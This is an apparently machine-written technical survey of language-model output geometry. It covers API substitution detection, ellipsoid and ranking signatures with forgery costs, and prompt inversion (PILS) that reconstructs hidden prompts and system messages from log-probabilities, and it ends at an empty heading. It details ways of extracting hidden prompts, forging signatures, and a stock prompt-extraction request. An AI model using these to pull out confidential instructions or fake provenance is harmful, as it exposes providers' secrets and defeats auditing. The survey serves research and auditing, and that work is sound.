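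The large residuals can't be ordinary distances either. A least-squares residual is never longer than the output, and a length of 550,000 over 256,000 tokens would require typical logits of about 1,100, far outside the range of about 100 that Carlini and colleagues reported. The figures are probably squared distances, which would make the true residual about 740, or 1.5 per token. The residuals for non-matching models would still be more than ten thousand times larger than those for matching models.

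Finlayson and colleagues had suggested a harder way to detect LoRA, by splitting the outputs from before and after the update into matrix factors, but left the algorithm to future work. Counting dimensions requires only the old subspace, so a customer who had extracted a closed model's subspace before an update could also use this method, though nobody has reported doing so on a commercial model.

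### Changes that look like updates

Logits can change without an update to the model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with different inference software and on different GPUs, and got different log-probabilities. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider may just have moved to new hardware.

The subspace should be less sensitive to hardware than the logits. Rounding differences in the inner layers change h, but Wh stays in the subspace for any h. Only errors in the final multiplication, or in the numbers the API reports, push an output outside it. An auditor can measure these errors by running the test on outputs known to come from the model.

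Storing W in a less precise number format is harder to distinguish from fine-tuning. Rounding changes nearly every entry of W slightly, so it can tilt the subspace in every direction, as a full fine-tune does. If rounding changed D's row in the four-token model from (−1, 0) to (−1.01, 0), the output for (2, 1) would have a residual of 0.008 in the old subspace. This is much smaller than the unrelated output's residual of 0.41, but a slight fine-tune could produce a similar residual. Neither group tested a change of format.

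Some providers also subtract a penalty from the logits of tokens that have already appeared, to reduce repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of model substitution, mentions a penalty of about 1.5 on a model developer's own API. If the API reports log-probabilities after the penalty, the affected tokens won't fit the subspace, and the auditor should leave them out.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

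A match is strong evidence that the output came from the candidate's output layer, but it is little evidence about the rest of the model. A copy with fine-tuned inner layers also matches. The clone that Gharami and colleagues built around an extracted output layer would match too, although they trained its other layers from scratch.

A mismatch doesn't prove that a model is original, because someone who copies an open model can evade the test with slight fine-tuning, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. Counting dimensions would still reveal a LoRA update, but not a small change to every entry of W, which adds as many dimensions as an unrelated model would. The auditor would then have to decide whether a small residual indicates a disguised copy, and no study has established a threshold.

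Anyone who knows the subspace can also fake a match by multiplying an arbitrary hidden state by the basis. In the four-token model, a forger could choose −1 for A and −2 for B, then calculate that D must be −5. A forger can even start from another model's real output. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) moved outputs of four open models into one another's subspaces while keeping the predictions for shared tokens as close as possible. A match is therefore weak evidence when the person supplying the log-probabilities has a reason to lie, although the same paper describes a second geometric constraint that is much harder to fake.

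### Other ways to check an API

The residual test would be cheap if APIs still allowed it. For a hidden size of 4,096, an auditor could measure 4,200 tokens, leaving about 100 values to test the fit. Using logit biases and top-five log-probabilities, the auditor would need about 1,050 calls, which would cost about half a cent at 2024 prices. The reference subspace needs to cover only the same 4,200 tokens, and obtaining it costs about $21 for a closed model and nothing for an open one. After that, hourly checks would cost about $46 a year.

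But Cai and colleagues call the subspace check impractical because no well-known provider returns full log-probabilities. Of the eleven providers they surveyed in March 2025, seven returned at most 20 log-probabilities per token and four returned none. Anthropic was one of the four, so an outsider could not have used its API to measure Claude's subspace and settle the allegation about Reflection 70B.

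Other methods need much less access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the letter "x" and request one token with its top-k log-probabilities. The log-probabilities fluctuate from call to call, so the researchers average them for each token and compare the averages from two periods. They then shuffle the samples between the periods many times, recalculating the difference each time, to judge whether the original difference is larger than chance would produce.

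Their later method, B3IT, needs only the token the API returns (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). It searches for prompts after which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, the API sometimes returns one and sometimes the other because of tiny numerical differences. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the API then returns the same token every time.

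Two further methods use longer samples of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an API's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model by counting how often two replies have the same token in the same position. *API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs the model on the API's replies, calculates how unlikely each reply is under that model, and counts those that are far too unlikely. Before counting, the auditor fits a single temperature to the whole batch to allow for a provider's ordinary settings.

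In the table, power is the share of real changes that a method detects. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Needed from the API | Needed for comparison | Cost | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test | At least d + 2 log-probabilities | Candidate's subspace | About $0.005 per output, plus $21 for a closed model's subspace | No measured rate |
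| Log-probability tracking | Top-k log-probabilities for one token | Earlier results | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | One token | Earlier results | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC 0.90 |
| Model equality testing | Text | Trusted copy or earlier text | Under $1 per audit | Median power 77% |
| API-TAIL | Text | Model's weights | Under $0.16 and 2–8 minutes on a GPU per audit | Power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests going to another model |

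The detection rates come from tests with different kinds of changes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But the 2025 tracking study compares three methods on the same 290 altered models. Model equality testing had an AUC of 0.670 and would cost $146 a year for hourly checks. Asking 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332. The margins of error for the algebra questions and tracking overlap, so tracking's clearest advantage is its lower price.

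Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods performed poorly on LoRA updates. The residual test would have missed these updates because Chauvin and colleagues applied them only to attention layers, which leaves W unchanged.

### Results on commercial APIs

All three approaches that compare outputs found differences in real services. Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (individual models offered by particular providers) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model would.

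Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, 34 of them on models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes the researchers asked about, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. B3IT flagged eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

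Neither method works on every endpoint. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable near-ties for B3IT on 73–78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a fifth of the replies came from a compressed version of the model. *API-TAIL* addresses this case. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 honest endpoints, but it had zero power in one setting, where 10% of the replies came from the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer.

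Mixed routing would also complicate the residual test. An auditor needs about a thousand calls to assemble one output, and if two models answered them, the combined values would fit neither subspace. To separate gpt-3.5-turbo's varying answers, Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every call and grouped the calls by the gap between those tokens' log-probabilities. An auditor could group calls the same way and test each group separately.

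Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which weights it is running. In their test it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but the provider has to install it. Without the provider's cooperation, an auditor could use log-probability tracking as a cheap first check and save the residual test for endpoints where tracking detects a change. Tracking can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, but the residual test can at least show whether the output layer is unchanged.

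## The ellipsoid constraint and signatures that are hard to forge

Anyone who knows a model's output subspace can invent log-probabilities that pass the residual test. But the model can't produce every point in that subspace, because the final normalisation fixes the length of the vector that enters the output layer. Its outputs therefore lie on the surface of an ellipsoid within the subspace, and an invented output almost certainly won't.

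### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The result always has length √d, so it lies on a sphere. W then stretches the sphere by different amounts in different directions, which turns it into an ellipsoid.

Suppose the four-token model has a normalisation step that gives every hidden state (a, b) a length of √5. The states (2, 1) and (1, 2) are then possible, but (3, 1) is not. Let u and v be the log-ratios of A and D to C. They equal −b and −2a − b, so a = (u − v)/2 and b = −u. Substituting these into the equation of the circle, a² + b² = 5, gives

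5u² − 2uv + v² = 20

which is the equation of an ellipse. The output for (2, 1), with u = −1 and v = −5, satisfies it. A forger who picks −1 for A and −3 for B can calculate that D must be −7, and this output passes the residual test. But the left-hand side of the equation is then 40, so the output is not on the ellipse.

Most real normalisation layers also multiply each entry by a learned scale, which we can treat as part of W because scaling is linear. Some then add a learned bias, which moves the ellipsoid's centre away from the origin. LayerNorm first subtracts the average entry, so its ellipsoid has one dimension fewer.

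Both kinds of layer also include a small constant, such as 0.00001, to prevent division by zero. This constant makes the vectors slightly too short, so the outputs fall just inside the ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues found that the vectors' lengths stayed within about 1.2% of the maximum in a model with a hidden size of 64, and within about 0.0015% in Llama 3 8B.

### Fitting the ellipsoid

An ellipsoid with centre c consists of the points x that satisfy

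(x − c)ᵀA(x − c) = 1

where A is a symmetric d-by-d matrix. Carlini and colleagues use this equation to recover W up to a rotation or reflection, whereas the subspace alone gives W only up to an invertible matrix. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect enough outputs to determine A and c, and subtract the first output from all of them.
2. Use the singular value decomposition to find the subspace, and express each output in d coordinates.
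3. Expand the equation. Each output then gives one linear equation in the unknown entries of A and Ac. Solve them all together.
4. Factor A into MᵀM.
5. Invert M and convert the result back to one row per token.

The last step works because W turns a sphere into the ellipsoid and M turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere. Applying W and then M therefore takes a sphere to a sphere, so the combined map must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with a change of size.

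The four-token model has no bias, so its ellipse has the form pu² + quv + rv² = 1, and three outputs are enough to find it. The hidden states (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2) give the equations

p + 5q + 25r = 1

4p + 8q + 16r = 1

4p = 1

The solution is p = 1/4, q = −1/10 and r = 1/20, which are the coefficients of the earlier equation divided by 20. Factoring the matrix A gives an M with rows (0.5, −0.1) and (0, 0.2). The rows of its inverse, (2, 1) and (0, 5), are the recovered rows for tokens A and D. B's row follows from the linear relation between the tokens.

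| Token | Row of W minus C's row | Recovered row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, −1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| D | (−2, −1) | (0, 5) |

The recovered rows are all √5 times too long because the procedure assumes that hidden states have length 1, but the angles between the rows are correct. For example, the rows for A and B are perpendicular in both columns. A customer could therefore use the recovered matrix, but not the subspace alone, to judge which tokens the model treats as similar.

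Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on Pythia-14M, which has a hidden size of only 128. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) repeated it on an artificial model with a hidden size of 64 and recovered W almost to machine precision. When Khilar added noise to the logits, the error in W grew in proportion to the noise, but the measured hidden size remained correct.

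Knowing W up to a rotation also gives the hidden states up to the same rotation. Khilar asked whether this would help an outsider recover the weights of the layer below. In an artificial model whose inputs to that layer varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could recover them. How far this applies to real transformers depends on how much their inputs to that layer vary, which Khilar did not measure.

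The main obstacle to fitting a large model's ellipsoid is the number of outputs required. An ellipsoid with an unknown centre has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, and each output supplies one equation. For d = 4,096, fitting the ellipsoid takes 8,394,752 outputs, compared with about 4,096 for finding the subspace. At 1,024 calls per output, the customer would need 8.6 billion calls, which would cost about $43,000 at the 2024 prices used earlier and take about 100 days at a thousand calls a second.

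The time needed to solve a system of equations grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Here the number of unknowns grows with d², so the time grows with d⁶, which is about 5 × 10²¹ operations for d = 4,096. *Robust Ellipsoid Fitting Using Axial Distance and Combination* (2023), a paper on fitting methods in general, gives the same growth rate. Pythia-14M's hidden size is 32 times smaller, so fitting its ellipsoid takes about a billion times fewer operations.

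### The ellipsoid as a signature

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson et al., October 2025; final version at ICLR 2026) proposes that this difficulty makes the ellipsoid useful for identifying models. The paper claims four properties for the signature, each of which has limits.

| Property | Meaning | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery-resistant | Without the weights, producing new outputs on the ellipsoid is impractical | Depends on the cost of known methods |
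| Naturally occurring | Every model with a final normalisation has an ellipsoid, so the provider need not add a watermark | Changing the output layer changes the signature |
| Self-contained | Checking an output requires neither the prompt nor the inner layers | The verifier needs W and the learned scale and bias |
| Compact and redundant | Each generation step carries the signature, so one is enough | The verifier needs at least d + 1 log-probabilities from that step |

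To check an output, the verifier works backwards through the output layer to the normalised vector and measures its length. If the model produced the output, the length is 1 in suitable units. The forged output with −1, −3 and −7 corresponds to the hidden state (3, 1), which is 1.41 times the correct length.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GPT OSS 20B, along with the second-to-last training checkpoint of OLMo 2. They first moved each output into the other models' subspaces, so that the residual test could not distinguish the models. The model that produced an output was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even for the two OLMo 2 checkpoints.

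The experiment shows that ellipsoids distinguish models well, but it did not test deliberate forgery. Forging these models' signatures would have been easy. Their weights are public, so a forger could choose any hidden state and rescale it to the correct length. Forgery resistance therefore applies only to models whose final layers are secret. As with the residual test, a match gives no information about the inner layers.

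If the verifier has only one output, it must also know the temperature T. Dividing the logits by T shrinks or enlarges the whole ellipsoid. In a model without a bias, every point of the subspace except the origin lies on some resized copy of the ellipsoid, so a forger could pass by claiming a suitable temperature. With several outputs, the verifier can check whether they all imply the same temperature.

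### A protocol for verifying outputs

Finlayson and colleagues compare the signature to a message authentication code (MAC), which lets two people who share a secret key check each other's messages. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the recipient recomputes it. If the tags differ, someone has altered or forged the message. In the proposed protocol, the ellipsoid is the key, and the log-probabilities are both the message and the tag, because their position shows which model produced them.

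The researchers imagine a law that requires providers to give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the user's log-probabilities against the provider's ellipsoid.

As with any MAC, whoever can check an output can also forge one, so the third party would have to keep the ellipsoid secret and users could not verify outputs themselves. A public-key digital signature avoids this problem because anyone can check it but only the holder of a private key can produce it.

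The protocol also verifies each step separately, so a user could collect real outputs whose most likely tokens spell out a harmful reply and present them in that order. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep a database of all its outputs, though this might be too expensive. Alternatively, the verifier could use prompt inversion to check whether the later outputs fit the earlier text. The ellipsoid also can't show whether the user told the model to repeat the harmful words.

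They acknowledge that an ordinary MAC would be more secure, but point out that the provider would have to add one. Their scenario already requires the provider to return log-probabilities and hand over the ellipsoid, so adding a MAC would be a small extra step. The ellipsoid has a clearer advantage for older outputs, because a court could order a provider to reveal it years later, even if the provider had never planned to sign anything.

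### How hard forgery is

The table gives Finlayson and colleagues' estimates of what it would take to extract an ellipsoid. The query costs use OpenAI's prices from September 2025.

| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Query cost | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| Llama model | 4,096 | 8.4 million | Not given | 254 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 | Not given |
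| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 16,167 years |

The fitting times are extrapolations from runs on 64 CPUs with hidden sizes of 8 to 256, and the researchers advise against taking them too literally. The figure for babbage-002 seems too high, because it matches a hidden size of 2,048, which belongs to the older babbage model. For babbage-002's hidden size of 1,536, the same curve gives about eight months.

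More hardware would greatly shorten these times. The fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so at full speed one could do 5 × 10²¹ operations in about 80 minutes. Memory is a bigger problem. Finlayson and colleagues could not use GPUs for large models because the system of equations is too big. For d = 4,096, it would fill about 560 terabytes, which is far too much for one GPU but not for a large cluster. The calculation is therefore out of reach for an ordinary user, but perhaps not for a government or a large AI company.

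It is also uncertain how accurately the ellipsoid can be fitted. In a test on a model with a hidden size of 64, the errors in the fitted ellipsoid stopped shrinking, even with about 40,000 outputs, nearly 20 times the minimum. The small constant in the normalisation caused this, and it matters less in larger models. The researchers did not test whether forgeries made from a fitted ellipsoid would pass verification.

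A faster fitting algorithm would remove most of the computational barrier. Finlayson and colleagues put the theoretical limit for solving the equations at d⁴ operations, though no known algorithm comes close. An algorithm that reached it would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations for d = 4,096, which a desktop computer could perform in minutes. Forgery would then cost little more than the queries, about $1,000 for babbage-002.

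Reducing the number of outputs seems harder. *Ellipsoids from Tangents* (2026) describes a method, tested in 15 to 20 dimensions, in which each tangent supplies d equations instead of one. But an API doesn't return tangents, and estimating one would take about d closely spaced outputs, so the method wouldn't reduce the number of outputs needed.

A forger might also find new points without fitting the whole ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to do this but can't rule it out, and they added "using currently known methods" to the abstract of the final version. A trivial method does exist for models without a bias, which include all the open RMSNorm models that Carlini and colleagues surveyed. Their ellipsoids are centred on the origin, so reversing the sign of every centred log-probability gives another point on the surface. This meets Finlayson and colleagues' formal definition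 of forgery, but the result is absurd because the least likely token becomes the most likely.

### Signatures from token rankings

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, seek a stronger guarantee from how a model ranks tokens. A model with a low-rank output layer cannot produce most rankings, so the verifier can use linear programming to check whether it could have produced a given one.

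This signature is sensitive to very small changes to the model's weights. After one training step that changed no weight of Pythia-70m by more than 0.000122, the altered model could not produce any of 100 full rankings from the original. A verifier can sometimes use only part of the ranking. In one test, the top 2,481 tokens were enough to distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version.

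The researchers prove that finding an output matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard. This result is stronger than the d⁶ estimate, but it concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how hard typical cases are. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and a hidden size of 64, they usually failed to fit a matrix to more than 50 rankings. Three of five attempts with 48 rankings succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 new rankings generated by the original matrix.

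The proof assumes that the forger sees only rankings. If the API also reveals log-probabilities, the forger can extract W up to an unknown invertible matrix, which doesn't affect the set of possible rankings. Even then, the copy might not be precise enough, because Carlini and colleagues' extraction errors were similar in size to the weight changes that ruled out all 100 rankings.

The proof also covers only forging a whole output matrix. Finlayson and colleagues point out that forging a single output might be easier, and how hard that is remains an open question for both signatures. For example, reversing a real ranking always gives another ranking that the model could produce.

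## Compressing many distributions into inputs for prompt inversion

Log-probabilities also contain information about the text that came before them, including text the user can't see. Companies that build products on a language model often put hidden instructions, called a system message, before the user's words. Prompt inversion is the attempt to reconstruct a hidden prompt like this from the model's outputs. Usually a second language model, the inverter, learns to do this from many examples of prompts and their outputs.

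An experiment by Morris and colleagues suggests why this can work. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared Llama 2's next-token distributions before and after. When the changed word was far back in the text, the KL divergence was close to zero, so the probabilities of likely next tokens had hardly changed. But many bits of the stored probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens.

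### Inverting a single distribution

The inverter that Morris and colleagues built in 2023 takes the full distribution for the first token of the reply as input. It is based on T5-base, a small open model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes text. T5-base expects a sequence of vectors with 768 numbers each, so the researchers cut Llama 2's 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces, passed each piece through its own small network, and gave T5 the results as if they were a text of 42 tokens. After training on about 2 million prompts, the inverter exactly reconstructed 27% of unseen prompts for the base version of Llama 2. For the chat version, it reconstructed 17%, and a variant optimised for that model reconstructed 23%. It often got the form of a question right but the details wrong. In a test on prompts with inserted personal details, it recovered 84% of the countries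 but only 2% of the last names.

A single distribution shows the model's state before it has written anything, but some clues about the prompt appear only later in the reply. One hidden prompt was "Tell me about a time you felt afraid", to which Llama 2 Chat replied that it was just an AI without emotions, including fear. An inverter that processed the reply step by step could not recover "afraid" until several steps in.

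Using more steps in the same format would be impractical. Storing 16 full distributions for each of 2 million training prompts would take about 4 terabytes for Llama 2 at 32-bit precision, and about 16 terabytes for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large. T5 would have to process 672 vectors per prompt instead of 42. A customer of a closed model would have to pay for 16 full distributions to recover one prompt.

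### Compressing each step

In June 2025, Nazir and colleagues solved the size problem with their theorem that the log-ratios of d suitable tokens equal the hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix. Those d numbers contain everything that the full distribution does. Their method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of d + 100 tokens and a reference token, and keep them for every prompt.
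2. Run the target model on a prompt with greedy decoding, and record the chosen tokens' log-ratios at each step of the reply.
3. Pass each step's log-ratios through an adapter, a small network that turns them into a vector of 768 numbers.
4. Feed these vectors to the T5 encoder, one per step. The decoder then writes its guess at the prompt.

For Llama 2 7B, which has a hidden size of 4,096, this reduces each step from 32,000 numbers to 4,196.

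Keeping the same tokens for every prompt matters. When Morris and colleagues trained on only the most likely tokens for each prompt, performance fell by about a fifth, even with the top 10,000, more than twice Llama 2 7B's hidden size. One possible reason is that the most likely tokens change from prompt to prompt, so the numbers come from different rows of W each time. With a fixed set of tokens, the same rows would multiply the hidden state every time, and the inverter could learn how the results relate to the prompt.

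The extra 100 tokens protect against rows of W that are nearly linearly dependent. Suppose a model has a hidden size of 2, and the two chosen tokens' rows differ from the reference row by (2, 0) and (1, 0.01). For a hidden state (a, b), the log-ratios are 2a and a + 0.01b. Only the second depends on b, and so weakly that rounding could erase b's effect. Adding a token whose row differs by (1, 1) gives the log-ratio a + b, which makes b easy to recover. For a hidden size of 4,096, the extra tokens make the input only 2.4% larger.

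It is unclear how much they help, because the researchers' comparison with the first d tokens changed both the number of tokens and the way of choosing them. Their blog post about the method, *Stealing Secret Prompts With 3× Accuracy* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025), says that almost any d tokens work in practice.

The adapter is a second compression and, unlike the first, can lose information. A linear adapter from 4,096 dimensions to 768 would discard at least 3,328 of them, so Nazir and colleagues used a nonlinear layer. It can preserve more of the hidden states that occur in practice, but it still has only 768 outputs. Their description of the method as "lossless" therefore applies to the log-ratios, not to what the encoder receives. They suggest a larger adapter might improve the results.

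They trained inverters for Llama 2 7B, its chat version, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 2 million prompts that Morris and colleagues used. Training took about a week on four GPUs. The log-ratios for 16 steps filled more than 500 gigabytes, about an eighth of what full distributions would need.

### What the inputs cost

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so the 2023 inverter would need that many values to recover one prompt. Nazir and colleagues count about 4,600 values for one compressed step, using the upper estimate of the model's hidden size. Twenty-one steps then take 96,600 values, or 98,700 with the 100 extra tokens at each step, which is still fewer than one full distribution.

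The number of API calls depends on how the customer obtains each value. With a reference token and top-five log-probabilities, 4,700 values take 1,175 calls. A 64-step reply, the longest in the PILS experiments, would take about 75,000 calls and cost roughly 38 cents at the 2024 prices used earlier. Bisection would take about 8 million calls for the same reply and cost roughly $41. The true cost would be somewhat higher because the customer has to include the reply so far in each call, or the biases would change the earlier tokens too.

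Training an inverter for a closed model would be far more expensive. Two million prompts with 16 steps each make 32 million compressed steps, which would require about 38 billion calls with the cheaper method. They would cost about $188,000 and take 14 months at a thousand calls a second. Nazir and colleagues tested PILS only on open models, whose log-probabilities they could compute themselves.

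### How many prompts PILS recovers

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each inverter reconstructed exactly from Llama 2 Chat. The ordinary instructions come from the same collection as the training prompts but were not used in training. The code prompts and the chat prompts, which come from a dataset that Anthropic published, are from outside that collection. Output2prompt, an inverter from 2024, uses only the text of the replies.

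| Inverter | Input | Ordinary instructions | Code prompts | Anthropic chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One full distribution | 17.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Morris and colleagues, optimised variant | One full distribution | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Output2prompt | Text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS trained on 1 step | 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS trained on 16 steps | 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
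| PILS trained on 16 steps | 32 steps | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS trained on 32 steps | 32 steps | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| PILS trained on 32 steps | 64 steps | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

One-step PILS tests the compression, since in theory it gives the inverter the same information as one full distribution. It did better than the plain 2023 inverter on ordinary instructions and about equally well on the other prompts. For the base version of Llama 2, one-step PILS recovered 27.0% of ordinary instructions and the plain inverter recovered 26.6%. The compression therefore seems to lose nothing that T5 could have used, even though the encoder receives one vector instead of 42. The optimised variant did better than one-step PILS on code and chat prompts with no more information, so the scores also depend on how well the researchers trained each inverter.

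With 64 steps, PILS recovered 51% of ordinary instructions, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On code prompts it recovered 60%, compared with 17%. Chat prompts remained hard, and PILS recovered 13% of them.

For the base version, asking the model for its prompt sometimes worked better than PILS. Morris and colleagues had written 20 such requests, including "Please tell me your prompt!" The best of them recovered 61.5% of code prompts and 64.5% of chat prompts exactly, while PILS with 32 steps recovered 48.1% and 35.4%. None of the requests recovered any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat, which had instructions not to reveal its prompt.

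Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. With 32 steps, PILS recovered 32.6% of its ordinary instructions and 21.6% of its code prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect the reason is Meta's more thorough safety and instruction training of the newer model. But they also trained its inverter for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, which could account for part of the difference.

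### Why later steps help

Models tend to repeat the prompt in their replies. Base models often copy it word for word, while chat models paraphrase it. For example, when the hidden prompt was "Write a Python script to find the average of numbers stored in an array," Llama 2 Chat first agreed, then restated the request in a sentence that ended with "array". An inverter given only 16 tokens of this reply misses that last word. This may be why increasing the steps from 16 to 32 raised exact recovery on code prompts from 23% to 57%.

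That jump happened without any further training. Inverters trained on 8 or more steps kept improving when given longer replies than those in training, although the gains eventually levelled off. Nazir and colleagues suggest that T5 had already learned to handle longer sequences before inversion training. T5 also represents positions relative to one another, so it has no position-specific weights that would be untrained at step 17. An inverter trained on a single step did not improve when given more steps.

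Most of the gain in accuracy thus comes from the extra steps, and the compression helps mainly by making those steps practical. Part of the gain could come from the text of the reply, which also grows with every step. On ordinary instructions to Llama 2 Chat, PILS with 16 steps recovered almost twice as many prompts as output2prompt. For the base version, the difference was small (44.7% versus 41.0%). The log-ratios seem to help most when the model doesn't repeat its prompt verbatim. This comparison is rough because the two inverters also differ in other ways.

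*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects more cleanly with a different kind of attack, which uses the target model's own weights to search for a prompt that reproduces its outputs. The experiments varied both the number of output tokens and the number of logits available for each. The table gives the percentage of prompts of one to three random tokens that were recovered exactly from a small model, TinyStories-33M.

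| Logits known per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the chosen token | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

Extra steps helped a lot when only a few logits were available. With all the logits, one step was enough, and more steps made the search slightly worse. The first hidden state therefore identifies a short prompt almost perfectly. Skapars and colleagues also cite a proof that different prompts lead to different hidden states.

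PILS benefits from later steps even though the first step already gives it all the information. This is probably because its inverter doesn't have the target's weights and can't check its guesses, so it has to learn how the prompt affects the hidden state. Later steps probably make the information from the first step easier to read. The evidence for longer prompts is indirect, however. For ten random tokens, the search succeeded only 14% of the time on the same small model, even with 100,000 iterations.

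### System messages

PILS recovers system messages poorly, though they are the most obvious target for inversion. Nazir and colleagues tested their 32-step inverter on two public collections of system messages, using 64 steps of Llama 2 Chat's reply to the question "Who are you?" They measured BLEU, which scores how much the short word sequences in two texts overlap, from 0 to 100. PILS scored 7.7 and 10.8 on the two collections, compared with 79.4 on ordinary instructions. Output2prompt scored 2.7 and 6.3. The researchers think the scores are low because developers train chat models not to reveal their system messages.

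Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each collection helped. On the second collection, BLEU rose to 16.4, compared with 5.6 for a fine-tuned output2prompt. But output2prompt was attacking GPT-3.5 in this comparison, and the test set contained only 29 messages. Output2prompt also uses four questions that together elicit 64 sentences, while PILS used one. Better questions might improve PILS's results, but the researchers used only one to isolate the effect of the system message.

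### Moving an inverter to another model

An attacker who can't afford to train an inverter for a closed model might reuse one trained on an open model. The two models usually have different vocabularies, so some of the inverter's chosen tokens may not exist in the closed model's. Nazir and colleagues get around this by choosing from the tokens both models share. Llama 2 shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral, 13,324 with GPT-4o and 9,651 with Llama 3, all well above Llama 2's hidden size of 4,096.

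The attacker takes the new model's log-probabilities for the shared tokens and uses least squares to find the Llama 2 hidden state that best reproduces them. Multiplying this state by Llama 2's output matrix gives values for Llama 2's whole vocabulary, including the tokens the inverter expects.

For example, suppose the four-token model is the old model, and a new model that shares tokens A, B and C with it gives them logits of 2, 1 and 4. No hidden state of the old model can match these, because the old model's logit for C is always the sum of its logits for A and B. The closest hidden state is (2.33, 1.33), which gives logits of 2.33, 1.33 and 3.67 for the shared tokens and −2.33 for D.

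Unlike the compression, this mapping loses information because it keeps only what lies in the old model's output subspace. The published formula also fits log-probabilities directly, so the constant that the softmax subtracts can distort the result. Using log-ratios on both sides would avoid this.

The next table shows how well the transfer worked. Token F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the inverter's guessed tokens that appear in the true prompt with the share of the true prompt's tokens that it guessed. The first row gives the 16-step inverter's results on the model it was trained for.

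| Target | Inverter | Ordinary instructions | Code prompts | Anthropic chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | PILS | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | PILS | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Morris and colleagues | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | PILS | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Output2prompt | 61.0 | 69.9 | 35.9 |

PILS lost about half its score or more on every new target, and output2prompt did much better than PILS on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS relies on features specific to one model. Two models can write similar replies from completely different hidden states, so an inverter that takes text as input has less to relearn. For a closed model, the options are therefore to train a new inverter, which is expensive, or to transfer an existing one, which works worse than inverting from the replies.

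### Later work on inversion

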